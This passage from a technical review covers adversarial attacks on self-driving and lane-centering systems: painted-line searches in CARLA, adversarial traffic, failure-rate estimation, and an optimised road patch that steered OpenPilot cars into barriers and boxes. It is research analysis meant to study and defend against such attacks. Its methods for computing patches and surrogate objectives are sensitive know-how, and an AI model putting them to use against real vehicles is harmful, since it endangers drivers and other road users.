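| Original | 88.2% | 0.331 | 83.1% | 0.315 |
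| Found in open loop | 88.3% | 0.337 | 85.7% | 0.424 |
| Found in closed loop | 80.1% | 0.401 | 78.8% | 0.431 |

On System A, the shapes found in open loop had almost no effect, and Sarva and colleagues concluded that such attacks do not generalise well to a car that reacts. On System B, however, the open-loop shapes made the ride almost as rough as the closed-loop shapes did, even though the perception score went up. An attacker who looked only at perception would have judged that attack a failure. Ride roughness is a measure of comfort, so these results do not show that either kind of shape causes collisions.

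*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) made a similar comparison for cameras, using printed patches on the road. With a 12-metre patch, an attack that simulated the car's changing position succeeded in 66% of scenarios, while one that applied expectation over transformations to a single frame succeeded in none. With a 36-metre patch, the rates were 100% and 50%. The feedback term cannot explain the whole gap, since the weaker attack also optimised over only one frame.

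### Success is a trajectory

An attack on a car's steering has to be judged by the car's path over time, rather than by a single output such as a classifier's label. Sato and colleagues attacked automated lane centering, a driver-assistance function that steers the car along the middle of its lane while a human stands ready to take over. They therefore counted a highway attack as successful only if it moved the car at least 0.735 metres sideways within 2.5 seconds, the average time a driver needs to react to a road hazard. That distance is enough for a typical US car to leave its highway lane; on narrower local roads, 0.285 metres is enough.

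A car wanders a little even without an attack. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026), which attacks driving models through their text input, accounts for this. At each step, it measures the attacked car's distance from a reference path and subtracts the same distance for an unattacked run. It counts an attack as successful if this excess, averaged over some window of at least w consecutive steps, exceeds a threshold.

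Suppose an attack succeeds when its excess deviation averages more than 0.5 metres over any window of at least three steps. An attack with excesses of 0, 0, 1.2, 0 and 0 metres fails, because no such window averages more than 0.4. An attack with excesses of 0, 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 metres succeeds, because the last three steps average 0.7. Scoring single steps would have counted the momentary jump in the first run as a success, and averaging over the whole run would have missed the growing deviation in the second.

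Such definitions make it hard to compare success rates between open-loop and closed-loop tests. In the open-loop test of Teymoorianfard and colleagues, the attacker could try many altered texts and needed only one to work. In the closed-loop test, the attacker was weaker, with only one random alteration per step. *KG-ASG* (2026), which generates dangerous traffic situations, warns against direct comparison for another reason. Its closed-loop rates are usually lower because the car can brake or steer away from a vehicle that would have hit it on its recorded path. This is compatible with Sarva and colleagues' result, because letting the car react makes a given attack less likely to succeed, but an attacker who includes those reactions in the search can find a stronger attack.

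### Errors have to last and agree in direction

Lane centering shows why one wrong frame rarely matters. The OpenPilot lane-centering system that Sato and colleagues studied processes 20 frames per second and can turn the steering wheel by at most 0.25° every 10 milliseconds, or 1.25° per frame. An attacked frame might make the controller command a 90° turn of the wheel, but the wheel turns only 1.25° before the next frame arrives. At 45 mph (72 km/h), this shifts the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres, according to Sato and colleagues.

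The following calculation estimates how many fooled frames it would take for the vehicle to leave its lane. It is the author's own, not a result from Sato and colleagues. It assumes a steering ratio of 15 (the steering wheel turns 15° for each degree of the front wheels), a wheelbase L of 2.7 metres between the front and rear axles, a constant speed v of 20.1 metres per second, and small angles.

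At the limit, the steering wheel turns 25° per second, so the front wheels turn at r = 25/15 = 1.67° per second, or 0.0291 radians per second. In the bicycle model, which treats each pair of wheels as one wheel, the car's heading changes at a rate of v/L times the front-wheel angle. Starting from straight ahead,

front-wheel angle: φ = r·t

heading: dψ/dt = v·φ/L, so ψ = v·r·t²/(2L)

sideways shift: dy/dt = v·ψ, so y = v²·r·t³/(6L)

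With the numbers filled in,

y = 20.1² × 0.0291 × t³ / (6 × 2.7) ≈ 0.73·t³ metres

The car's sideways shift reaches 0.735 metres after about one second, or 20 frames. The shift grows with the cube of time, so it is only about 1 centimetre after 5 frames and 9 centimetres after 10. The formula gives 0.09 millimetres after a single frame. Turning the wheel the full 1.25° at the start of that frame would give 0.27 millimetres, close to Sato and colleagues' upper limit.

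These figures assume that the attack steers the car in the same direction on every frame. If it instead fools every other frame, and each correct frame turns the wheel back to straight, the front wheels point left by only 0.04° on average. The car is then about 5 centimetres off course after one second instead of 73, and it needs about 3.7 seconds to move 0.735 metres, which gives an average driver time to react. The car's path depends on which frames the attack fools and in which direction, so a frame-by-frame score of 50%, which would look respectable for a sticker on a sign, is not enough to predict it.

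The formula gives the shortest departure time the steering limit allows, without accounting for delays or corrections. It would predict about 0.8 seconds for a simulated highway attack at 65 mph in which Sato and colleagues measured 0.97 seconds.

### The policy can steer back

An attacked car may steer back after it leaves its path. *Finding Adversarial Examples for Simulated Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Boloor and colleagues, 2020) describes a car that begins to swerve towards the opposite lane, then corrects its steering once its camera records the road from the wrong position. The perturbation therefore has to work from the normal path and from the positions the car reaches while correcting. Yang and colleagues approximated these positions by recording drives with small deviations to the left and right, and optimised one pattern for all of them.

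It is hard to tell from open-loop errors whether a vehicle can recover. *ChauffeurNet* (2018) compared two versions of a learned driving model on 10,000 examples of expert driving. The version whose predicted waypoints were closer to the expert's drove far worse in closed loop. No attacker was involved, but the result suggests that a larger prediction error doesn't prove an attack is more dangerous.

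Recovery can also make the attacker's score unreliable. To push a car left, an attacker might minimise the sum of its steering angles, with left as negative. If an attack produces angles of −4°, −4°, +4° and +4°, where the last two are the policy's correction, the sum is 0, the same as for a car that drove straight, although this car may already have hit something. Boloor and colleagues found this problem when testing lines painted on a simulated road. Their driving model was trained to recover from random starting positions, and on a straight road its steering sum was similar for successful and failed attacks. Adding up the absolute differences from an unattacked drive gives 16° in the example and worked better in their tests, but the attacker can no longer choose the direction.

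### Infractions, gradients and simulation time

The attacker usually wants to cause an infraction, which either happens or does not. If the objective J is 1 when the car leaves its lane and 0 otherwise, then on a highway a pattern that shifts the car 10 centimetres and one that shifts it 70 centimetres both score 0. The gradient of J is zero almost everywhere, so the attacker can't use it to find out that the second pattern nearly works. Attackers therefore use a surrogate objective, a quantity that changes smoothly and should rise as an infraction gets closer. The steering sum is an example of how a surrogate can fail.

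Even with a smooth score, parts of the loop may have no usable gradient:

- **The renderer, R.** Hanselmann and colleagues could not differentiate through CARLA's camera images. *UNDREAM* (2025) reports the same limitation for photorealistic simulation platforms in general and offers software that connects them to differentiable renderers.
- **The driving software, π.** In lane centering, a neural network detects the lane, but ordinary code computes the desired path and the steering angle. Sato and colleagues point out that many of these steps are not differentiable with respect to the image, and their attack bends the detected path instead.
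- **The vehicle, F.** A steering limit removes the gradient wherever it applies. If the wheel can turn only 1.25°, requests for 20° and 90° have the same effect, and a small change to either request has none.

One solution is to approximate the missing parts. *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns* (2021) trained a network to predict the next frame of a simple racing game and computed gradients through its predictions over a window of time, so the attack can only be as good as those predictions.

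Another approach is to ignore part of the gradient. Hanselmann and colleagues used a differentiable policy and renderer to search for movements of other vehicles that would cause a collision. They compared the full gradient with a shortcut that omitted the part passing through the policy and renderer. With 180 seconds of computing per scenario, the shortcut found collisions in 82.5% of scenarios and the full gradient in 75.8%, because each full-gradient iteration took 3.27 seconds instead of 1.90. The best search without gradients found collisions in 68.3%.

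The shortcut works because moving another car changes its distance from the victim even if the victim does not react. A sticker or a painted line affects the victim's motion only through the image and the policy, so if the attacker leaves those out, the gradient is zero.

Without a gradient, the attacker has to find a pattern by trial and error, and each trial is a drive. Boloor and colleagues' simulated drives took 20 to 40 seconds each. Estimating the gradient for a single step on a patch of 10,000 independent pixels, changing one pixel at a time, would take 10,000 drives. At 30 seconds each, that is about three and a half days. Attackers who search in a simulator therefore describe the pattern with a few numbers, such as a line's position and angle. More detailed simulations take longer. In one of Sarva and colleagues' scenarios, a 100-run search took 19.6 hours on a graphics processor,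 or nearly 12 minutes per run.

### Where control is easier to attack

The control loop does not always protect the car, because a drive may contain hundreds of frames and the attacker needs to cause only one infraction. Small errors can also add up to a larger one that no single frame would reveal.

*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes an attack that covers a vehicle with a fixed pattern that looks different from different angles. As the self-driving car moved relative to the vehicle, the detected box shifted from its true place by 0.31, 0.63 and 0.91 metres over successive frames. Because the shift grew steadily, the vehicle seemed to be moving into the car's path, and the car braked hard. If the vehicle is 1.8 metres wide and the shift is sideways, the first box still overlaps the true one by 71% of their combined area and would pass the usual test for a correct detection,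 while the last overlaps by 33% and would fail. The planner reacted to the apparent motion, which a test of separate images does not measure.

Feedback can also make an error grow, as in the invented example with k = −0.2. A car that has drifted to the edge of the road records images that may be rare in its training data, so its next command may be worse. *AD²* (2026) describes such cascading errors as a danger of closed-loop driving under attack, but says researchers have barely studied how robust end-to-end driving models are in this setting.

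### The two kinds of attack compared

| | Static-image attack | Control attack |
|---|---|---|
| Images | A fixed set, whatever the model returns | Each image depends on where earlier commands moved the car |
| Success | A wrong label, missing box or wrong measurement | A lane departure, unneeded stop or collision, often within a time limit |
| Usual score | Share of images or frames fooled | Deviation from an unattacked drive, or infractions |
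| Errors over time | Every fooled frame counts equally, in any order | Errors usually have to persist and push the same way |
| Size of error needed | Enough to change the output for one image | May be small in each frame if the errors add up |
| Reaction of the system | None | The policy may correct the error or enlarge it |
| Gradient | Usually one backward pass through the model | Also passes through the renderer, controller and vehicle physics, where it may not exist |
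| Cost of one trial | One run of the model | One drive, such as 20 to 40 seconds in Boloor and colleagues' simulator |

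## Searching for attacks by running a driving simulator

An attacker who can't compute a gradient can paint patterns on a simulated road, have the car drive over them, and keep the ones that cause a crash. In *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, He and colleagues (2019) did this in the CARLA simulator with an exhaustive search over patterns of plain black lines. They wanted a pattern that was easy to paint and that people would ignore because it looked like tyre marks. In a second paper that year, Boloor and colleagues used a guided search instead.

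The attacks targeted two end-to-end driving models that come with CARLA. One learned by imitating human driving in the simulator, and the other by reinforcement learning, in which it tried actions and received rewards for good ones.

### Describing a line with a few numbers

The researchers drew their patterns on a 200-by-200-pixel canvas, which the simulator laid across the full width of the road. A single line is defined by its position across the canvas (0 to 200), its rotation (0 to 180 degrees) and its width. A pair of parallel lines also has a gap between them, so it has only four parameters.

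In the first paper, Boloor and colleagues varied these parameters in steps and ran one drive for each pattern. A typical drive lasted 60 to 100 frames at 10 frames per second. For every frame, they recorded how much of the car was in the opposite lane or on the sidewalk, and how hard it hit anything. They ranked collisions as the most dangerous outcome, followed by leaving the road and then entering the opposite lane.

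Some patterns caused infractions by both drivers, and two lines generally did more harm than one. The driver trained by reinforcement learning did worse than the one trained by imitation. Cars crashed or drove off the road more often on right turns than on left turns or straight roads, which surprised the researchers.

A sweep soon takes too long. Twenty values for each of four parameters make 160,000 patterns, which at 30 seconds per drive would take about 56 days on one copy of the simulator. The researchers could run 16 copies at once, which would cut the time to three and a half days, but a fifth parameter with 20 values would raise it to 69 days.

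### Three ways to score a drive

A guided search needs a score that tells a near miss from a harmless pattern. Boloor and colleagues compared three such surrogate objectives. Let aₜ be the steering command in frame t and xₜ the car's position, and let a⁰ₜ and x⁰ₜ be the same quantities in a drive without the pattern:

steering sum = Σ aₜ

absolute steering difference = Σ |aₜ − a⁰ₜ|

path deviation = Σ ‖xₜ − x⁰ₜ‖

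Positive commands steer right, so the attacker minimises the steering sum to push the car left and maximises it to push the car right. The attacker always maximises the other two scores, which don't depend on the direction.

### Bayesian optimisation, step by step

Bayesian optimisation is a search method for functions that are slow to evaluate. It builds a fast statistical model of the score, usually a Gaussian process, and uses it to choose which pattern to test in the next simulated drive. For any untried pattern, the model gives a predicted score μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. Under the model's assumption that similar patterns get similar scores, σ is small close to patterns already tried and large far from them.

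The search goes as follows:

1. Draw 400 patterns at random, run a drive with each, and record the scores.
2. Fit the statistical model to all the scores so far.
3. Use the model to find the untried pattern with the largest expected improvement.
4. Run a drive with that pattern, add its score to the data, and return to step 2, until the search has made 600 guided drives.

If J\* is the best score so far, the expected improvement of a pattern δ is the average amount by which its score J(δ) would exceed J\*, counting a worse score as zero:

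EI(δ) = E[max(0, J(δ) − J\*)] = (μ − J\*)·Φ(z) + σ·φ(z), with z = (μ − J\*)/σ

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. The first term rewards a high predicted score and the second rewards uncertainty.

Suppose the best score so far is 10. Pattern A is close to the best one, with μ = 10 and σ = 0.5. Its z is 0, so its expected improvement is 0.5 × 0.399 ≈ 0.20. Pattern B lies in a region with few drives, with μ = 8 and σ = 4. Its z is −0.5, so its expected improvement is −2 × 0.309 + 4 × 0.352 ≈ 0.79. The search tries B, even though the model predicts a lower score for it. If B then scores 7, the model lowers its predictions and its uncertainty for that region, and the search is likely to go back to patterns like A.

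At 20 to 40 seconds each, 1,000 drives took about 5.6 to 11 hours if they ran one after another. The random drives can run in parallel, but the guided ones can't in this basic form, because the choice of each drive depends on the result of the previous one.

### Why the steering sum misleads the search

On right turns, 95.2% of the guided drives ended in a collision when the score was the absolute steering difference, compared with 9.5% when it was the steering sum. The driver and the search method were the same in both cases.

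The reason is the cancellation described earlier. When the car steers back, its corrections offset the swerve in the sum. A pattern that causes a violent swerve can therefore score no better than one that hardly affects the car, in which case the search does not favor it.

The earlier sweep had made the steering sum look adequate. Among 375 double-line patterns on a right turn, the three with the lowest steering sums looked much like the three that caused the hardest collisions. Both results can be right. After a complete sweep, the attacker only needs the most extreme score to belong to a damaging pattern. A guided search also relies on intermediate scores to choose where to test next, and recovery affects those scores too.

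### How to read the collision rates

On straight roads, 7.5% of the guided drives ended in a collision when the score was the absolute steering difference. The guided drives are not a random sample of painted lines, because once the search has found a damaging pattern, it tends to try similar ones. Neither this rate nor the 95.2% rate is therefore the chance that a painted line makes the car crash. The 95.2% rate means that the search found a damaging region early and stayed there. An attacker needs only one pattern that causes a crash, and the 7.5% rate still amounts to 45 crashes in 600 drives.

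A low rate may also reflect a weak search. Yang and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, repeated the Bayesian search in 40 CARLA scenarios, again with 400 random and 600 guided drives. They compared it with a gradient method that needed 61 simulator runs. Both methods painted rectangles on the road. The researchers scored the drives using the rules of a CARLA driving competition, in which a lane violation adds 2 penalty points, a collision with a vehicle 6 and a collision with a pedestrian 9. The table gives the average penalty per drive with randomly placed cars and pedestrians.

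| Scenario | One black rectangle: Bayesian search | One black rectangle: gradient method | Five coloured rectangles: Bayesian search | Five coloured rectangles: gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 2.24 | 2.33 | 1.69 | 4.86 |
| Left turn | 4.70 | 4.15 | 5.60 | 6.65 |
| Right turn | 5.14 | 6.90 | 7.92 | 9.04 |

Right turns were again the easiest to attack and straight roads the hardest. But with five rectangles, the gradient method caused almost three times as many penalty points on straight roads as the Bayesian search did. Much of the apparent safety of straight roads therefore came from the Bayesian search's failure to find stronger attacks.

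The Bayesian search also did worse with four rectangles than with three: the car's average deviation from its normal path fell from 0.93 to 0.70. A perfect search would never do worse with an extra rectangle, because four can reproduce any pattern of three if one lies exactly on top of another. But four rectangles have 28 parameters to set instead of 21, and a thousand drives were evidently too few to search them well.

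The patterns' effect also depended on the light. The Bayesian search ran in clear weather at noon, and in those conditions its five-rectangle patterns made the car lose 4.73 points on average. With the same patterns, the loss fell to 3.56 points under cloud and 2.67 at sunset.

### Why black lines can steer a car

Boloor and colleagues used network deconvolution to find out what the imitation-trained driver responded to. This technique traces chosen activations inside a network back through its layers to the pixels that caused them. They used the 200 strongest activations in the fifth convolutional layer and compared three scenes.

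On a right turn with no added paint, the activations traced the curve of the double yellow line, and the driver steered right (+0.58). With two black lines painted on the road, the activations traced those lines instead, and the driver steered left (−0.18). On an ordinary left turn, the activations traced the kerb, and the driver also steered left (−0.24). The researchers concluded that the network had probably mistaken the painted lines for a kerb and steered left to avoid it.

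If they are right, this may help explain why right turns are so vulnerable. A driver that mistakes paint for a kerb steers left, which is roughly correct on a left turn but takes the car across the opposite lane on a right turn. The explanation also fits the finding that the most reliable patterns had rotations in a narrow range, 90 to 115 degrees, because a line would have to lie at a particular angle to look like a kerb across the car's path.

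The evidence is one frame from each scene, and the researchers call the kerb explanation speculation. The pictures show where the strongest activations came from, but not whether those activations caused the steering command. Testing that would require changing the activations and observing whether the command changes too.

### Making the car follow another route

An attacker who wants to cause a crash may not care how it happens. Boloor and colleagues also tried what they call hijacking, in which the painted lines have to make the car follow a path chosen by the attacker. Their success rates ranged from 0 to 25.9% over six changes of route.

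The low rates are unsurprising, because a hijacking pattern has to pull the car off its route and then let it drive normally along the new one. It also has to overcome the navigation command, since the imitation-trained driver receives an instruction such as "turn right" along with the image. The absolute steering difference is no use for finding such patterns because it rewards any departure from the normal drive, including those that end in a wall. Hijacking may do more harm than making the car brush a kerb, but it was much harder to achieve with this driver and these patterns.

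All these results come from a simulator, and the driving agents tested were simple by later standards. *AD2* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent CARLA agents in closed loop, with attacks such as using sound waves to blur the camera image.

### Searching over what other road users do

The same search works if the parameters describe someone's behaviour instead of a painted line. *D4+* (2025) searches over sequences of driving manoeuvres in CARLA, using Bayesian optimisation and a second method based on repeated sampling. In *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* (2026), Bayesian optimisation sets the timing of an encounter between a car and a simulated pedestrian. The score is the post-encroachment time, which is the time between one of them leaving the point where their paths cross and the other reaching it. The researchers kept encounters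 that scored less than 1.5 seconds. They concede that a simple sweep would have been enough for a single parameter.

Geng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Driving in Corner Case*, tested two well-known end-to-end driving models, UniAD and VAD, in adversarial traffic. Both models were trained on real camera recordings, which look different from an ordinary simulator's graphics. The test platform therefore simulates the traffic and uses an image generator to turn lane and vehicle positions into realistic camera views. The model under test plans a path from these views, the simulated car follows it, and the generator produces the next views.

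Each test consists of two drives through the same recorded piece of traffic. In the first, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, and the platform records the path of the model under test. A prediction model then proposes 32 paths that one of the other vehicles might plausibly take, and the platform picks the one with the highest score:

score = p · c^w₁ · e^(−w₂·J), with c = γ^(k − 1)

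Here p is the probability the prediction model assigns to the path, and k is the time step at which the path would first hit the tested car's recorded path. The factor γ is below 1, so an early collision scores higher than a late one. J measures how jerky the movement is, and w₁ and w₂ weight collisions and jerkiness. In the second drive, the vehicle follows the chosen path and the model under test must respond to it.

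This example uses invented values, with γ = 0.9 and w₁ = w₂ = 1. A smooth cut-in with p = 0.10, J = 0.2 and a collision at step 11 scores 0.10 × 0.349 × 0.819 ≈ 0.029. A violent swerve with p = 0.02, J = 0.5 and a collision at step 3 scores 0.02 × 0.81 × 0.607 ≈ 0.010. The platform therefore chooses the cut-in, although the swerve would cause a collision eight steps sooner.

Geng and colleagues ran both models through 500 recorded segments. Every score in the table runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The driving score combines safety, progress and comfort with the share of the route the car completed.

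| Model and traffic | No collision | Stays on drivable road | Segments completed | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, recorded traffic | 0.892 | 0.976 | 0.867 | 0.683 |
| UniAD, adversarial traffic | 0.550 | 0.978 | 0.398 | 0.356 |
| VAD, recorded traffic | 0.854 | 0.929 | 0.806 | 0.615 |
| VAD, adversarial traffic | 0.574 | 0.941 | 0.408 | 0.340 |

Under attack, UniAD completed fewer than half as many segments as its baseline, and VAD completed about half as many as its own. Both models stayed on the road as well as before, so the drop came from collisions with other vehicles. Painted lines instead cause the car to leave its lane when nothing is in its way.

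Fault is harder to assign in these collisions. A human driver would ignore black lines on the road, so a crash caused by them counts against the driving model. When another car cuts in, a careful human might crash too. The score favours plausible movements, but a plausible movement can still make a collision unavoidable, and Geng and colleagues do not report checking for this. In one of their examples, UniAD planned an evasive path but still hit the other vehicle, while VAD took no evasive action.

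The test conditions may also have made the models slower to react or less accurate than they would be with a real camera. The loop between the model and the traffic ran only twice a second, and a car at 10 metres per second travels 5 metres between updates. UniAD's score for detecting objects was 37.9 on real photographs and 18.5 on generated ones. Image quality can't explain the whole drop in the table, because the drives in recorded traffic also used generated images. But a model that detects vehicles late may drive safely in calm traffic and still fail when one cuts in.

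Results for the same models vary widely between platforms. In adversarial traffic, UniAD completed 67.9% of its route on average and VAD 64.8%. In another closed-loop test with dangerous scenes, *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports route completion of 11.4% for UniAD and 23.5% for VAD. An adaptation method raised these figures to 89.1% and 97.8%, but the models' no-collision scores rose by only about 3 and 5 points. Completing the route and avoiding collisions therefore appear to be separate problems, and a single driving score may not show which one a model has.

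### Estimating how often a driver fails

Searches over painted lines or adversarial traffic don't measure how often a car would fail in ordinary use, because they select for cases that cause damage. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) developed a search that also estimates the failure rate. They tested cars trained by reinforcement learning in TORCS, a racing simulator, with no other cars on the track. The search varied the shape of the track, and any collision with a wall counted as a failure.

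The typical agent crashed on about one in 1,000 randomly drawn tracks. Crashes were too rare to guide a search, and the researchers had no smooth score, such as a steering difference, only a record of whether the agent crashed. Versions of the agent from earlier in training had crashed much more often, so the researchers trained a network on those crashes to predict how likely a given track is to cause one. The search then drew 1,000 tracks at random, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent crashed.

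This took a median of 5 drives, while random testing took 198 times as many. The search took 1.1 minutes of computing time, plus 5 minutes to train the predictor, compared with 2.7 hours for random testing. For a simulated humanoid that had to stay on its feet, the reduction was about 3,100-fold.

To estimate the failure rate, the researchers drew risky tracks more often than they would normally occur and corrected for this afterwards:

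estimated failure rate = (1/n) · Σ Wᵢ·Cᵢ, with Wᵢ = p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Cᵢ is 1 if the agent crashed in drive i and 0 otherwise. The weight Wᵢ is p/q, where p is the track's normal probability and q is its probability in the test. Suppose 1% of tracks have a sharp bend, and the agent crashes on 10% of those and never on the others. Its true failure rate is then 0.1%. If half of 100 test drives use tracks with sharp bends, about 5 will end in a crash. Each crash has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is 5 × 0.02/100 = 0.1%. If the tracks were drawn at their normal probabilities instead, 100 drives would probably include no crashes.

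Uesato and colleagues needed 750 drives in the racing simulator to get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence, compared with 11,000 for random testing.

The method depends on weak and strong agents failing in similar ways. If the final agent has a new weakness that its earlier versions lacked, the predictor may assign a low risk to the tracks that expose it, and with a limited number of drives the estimated failure rate will often be too low. The failure rate is meaningful because the search draws only tracks that the agent could meet anyway, but this also means the search cannot find a deliberate attack such as a painted line. These agents could not have seen a painted line because they received only 15 numbers describing the car's movement and the track, and no camera image.

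## Computing attacks with a model of the vehicle's motion

An attacker who wants to set every pixel of a printed patch, rather than the few numbers that describe a painted line, needs a gradient. If the renderer or the driving software doesn't provide one, researchers replace it with a simpler version that does. Yang and colleagues' gradient method, for example, used a differentiable approximation of how a rectangle on the road changes the camera image.

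Sato and colleagues attacked OpenPilot's lane-centering software with a "dirty road patch", a grey rectangle on the road with a pattern that resembles dirt. They computed the patch from one recorded drive along the road and a few equations that predict where the car would go, rather than with a simulator. The optimisation may take thousands of rounds, and running a real car or a simulator in every round would be too slow. A simulator would also need a detailed 3D model of the road.

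### Predicting what the camera would record

The method works as follows:

1. Record camera frames on the target road, with the lane-centering system on and no patch present.
2. Convert each frame to a bird's-eye view and insert the patch at the same place on the ground every time.
3. Run the lane-centering software on the first frame to get a steering command.
4. Use a motion model to predict the car's position and heading at the next frame.
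5. Shift and rotate the next bird's-eye view by the difference between the predicted and the recorded position. Convert it back to the camera's view, run the software on it, and return to step 4 until the recording ends.
6. Compute a gradient from all the frames, update the patch, and return to step 2. Stop when the predicted path deviates far enough from the original one.

The motion model is the bicycle model used above to estimate how quickly a car can leave its lane. It needs only the car's speed and published dimensions such as the wheelbase.

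As an invented example, suppose the model predicts that the attacked car is 0.2 metres to the left of its recorded position and has turned 1° left. A spot on the road 7 metres ahead of the recorded car then lies about 0.2 + 7 × 0.017 ≈ 0.32 metres to the right of the camera's line of sight. At 20 pixels per metre, the spot moves about 6 pixels right in the bird's-eye view.

The warped frames are distorted and have gaps at the edges, but when Sato and colleagues shifted one frame by a metre and rotated it by 10°, the central area that the lane-detection network uses was still complete. A network that uses the whole frame would be harder to attack this way.

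In step 6, the researchers compute how each pixel in each frame affects the objective, keep the values for the patch, and project them onto the bird's-eye view. They then average the projected values over the frames, weighting each frame by the number of patch pixels visible in it so that early frames, in which the patch is complete but small, don't dominate. The projected values only approximate the true gradient because the researchers did not differentiate the image-conversion code.

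The gradient used in each update also leaves out part of the chain rule given earlier. It includes the patch's effect on each image, but not how a small change to the patch would move the car and so change later images. The method accounts for this movement by synthesising all the frames again in the next round, so that each update uses views from the path that the current patch would cause.

### Bending the detected lane

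OpenPilot's network detects points on the lane lines, and the software computes a desired path by fitting curves to these points. Sato and colleagues optimised the shape of this path because the later steps that turn it into a steering angle have no usable gradient.

For an attack to the left, their lane-bending objective amounts to

minimise −Σₜ Σ_d ρₜ′(d) + λ · Σₜ ‖Ωₜ‖ over the patch

Here ρₜ(d) is the sideways position of the desired path d metres ahead in frame t, with left as positive, and ρₜ′(d) is its slope. The term ‖Ωₜ‖ measures how visible the perturbation is, and λ sets the penalty for it. For an attack to the right, the first term changes sign.

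The slopes can stand in for the steering angle because the controller follows the path, steering left when it bends left. The path comes from fitting a polynomial to the points on each lane line by least squares, which has an exact formula, and averaging the left and right polynomials to find the centre. Both steps are differentiable, so the attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the path by backpropagating through the network.

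For example, the path ρ(d) = 0.01d² lies 1 metre to the left at a distance of 10 metres. Its slopes at 1, 2, …, 10 metres are 0.02, 0.04, …, 0.20, which add up to 1.1. A straight path scores 0 whether it lies directly ahead or half a metre to the left, although the controller would steer left to reach the second. The sum roughly measures how far left the far end of the path lies relative to the near end, so bending only the distant part also improves the score, even if the controller hardly uses that part.

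This surrogate objective can therefore reward the wrong pattern, as can the steering sum in the simulator searches. Sato and colleagues limit this risk by feeding the steering commands that OpenPilot actually computes into the motion model and ending the optimisation only when those commands would move the car far enough.

The optimisation can only brighten the patch's grey base, must keep it darker than the lane markings, and in the main tests could change only half of its pixels. Where the patch covers existing lane lines, the researchers redraw them. They also add random errors to the car's predicted position and heading during the optimisation, and blur the patch, so that the attack does not depend on an exact path or a sharp image.

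### Eighty attacks on recorded drives

Sato and colleagues tested the attack on OpenPilot version 0.7.0, released in December 2019. They chose 40 ten-second clips from real drives in California, half on highways and half on local roads, and tried to steer the car left and right in each, for a total of 80 scenarios. The patches were 5.4 metres wide and 24 to 36 metres long, and began 7 metres ahead of the car.

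With the strongest penalty on visibility, the attack moved the car out of its lane in 97.5% of scenarios, after an average of 0.903 seconds. With two weaker penalties, it succeeded in every scenario, after averages of 0.887 and 0.886 seconds. These times are well below the 2.5 seconds the researchers allow for a driver to react, and not far above the minimum possible under the steering limit.

The comparison with reaction time assumes that the driver does nothing until the car begins to drift, but a driver who distrusts the patch could take over sooner. In an online survey of 100 drivers, fewer than 25% said they would take over one second before the car left its lane, even with the most visible pattern. At 2.5 seconds before, fewer than 15% said they would for the two fainter patterns, about the same share as for a plain grey patch. The drivers were responding to still pictures, so the survey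 is weak evidence of how quickly people intervene in a moving car.

A more basic limitation is that the researchers scored the 80 scenarios with the same motion model and image warping they had used to compute the patches. An error in either could make a patch look effective both when it was computed and when it was scored. As a partial test, they added random errors to the car's movement at every control step. Even when the car was about 1 metre from its predicted positions, the attack succeeded in 95% of scenarios. Starting the car near the edge of the lane instead of the centre lowered the success rate to 88% at worst. But the images in these tests still came from warped recordings.

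The patch's pattern mattered as well as its size. For comparison, the researchers drew a solid white line inside the patch area, trying every pair of end points at 20-centimetre intervals. The best line succeeded in 2.5% of scenarios with a 12-metre-long area and 54% with a 36-metre-long area. Existing lane markings probably make it harder for a single extra line to mislead the network.

The attack also worked on the lane-detection networks from two older OpenPilot versions, succeeding in 90% and 100% of scenarios with new patches computed for each. Patches computed for one version succeeded against another 63% of the time on average, so an attacker who has the wrong software version loses much of the advantage of white-box access.

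### From a paper road to a real car

Sato and colleagues tested parts of the attack separately, and no single experiment covered every step from a full-size printed patch to the movement of a real car.

To test the effects of printing and the camera on the attack, the researchers built a one-twelfth-scale road out of paper and put OpenPilot's own camera device in front of it. Without the patch, the software output a steering angle of 0.9° to the right. With the patch, it output 24.5° to the left, close to the 23.4° predicted when the patch was computed. The angle stayed between about 20° and 25° under 12 lighting conditions, and between about 23° and 26° from 45 camera positions.

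The brightest of those conditions was 1,210 lux, similar to an overcast midday and about 1% of bright sunlight. The camera's automatic exposure may compensate for some of that difference, but the experiment did not test glare or hard shadows. The camera was also stationary during each measurement, so this was an open-loop test of the steering decision.

The closed-loop test ran OpenPilot 0.6.6 in LGSVL, a driving simulator with its own graphics and vehicle physics. The patch was 70 metres long, about twice the length of those in the main tests. The attack was meant to make the car hit a concrete barrier at 65 mph on a simulated highway and an oncoming truck at 45 mph on a local road. The car collided in every run from all 18 starting positions. Without the attack, it deviated by no more than about 2 centimetres. When it started off-centre, it first steered back towards the middle of the lane,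 then swerved left when the patch took effect.

This is stronger evidence than the recorded drives because the simulator, not the attacker's motion model, determined the car's path. It still covers only two scenes. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021) reran the attack in LGSVL at 20 metres per second with patches in several positions. The car deviated by 0.8 to 1.2 metres, and a modified path planner reduced the deviations by 55% to 91%.

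The simulator left out the other safety functions of a production car, so Sato and colleagues installed OpenPilot on a 2019 Toyota Camry. They placed cardboard boxes just outside its lane and drove at about 28 mph. The car hit the boxes in all 10 trials with the attack, five times with its front and five with its side, and in none of the 10 trials without the attack.

The researchers recorded the lane-detection network's outputs during a simulated attack, then used them to replace the outputs on a real Camry driving at the same speed. The road had no patch, and the Camry's camera and network played no part in creating the error.

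The test shows that a realistic sequence of wrong lane detections can, after passing through the controller and the steering limit, still move a real car far enough to hit something. The car's safety functions did not prevent this. The lane-departure warning stayed silent because it relied on the same false lane detections. The collision warning sounded in 5 of the 10 trials, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and automatic emergency braking never activated.

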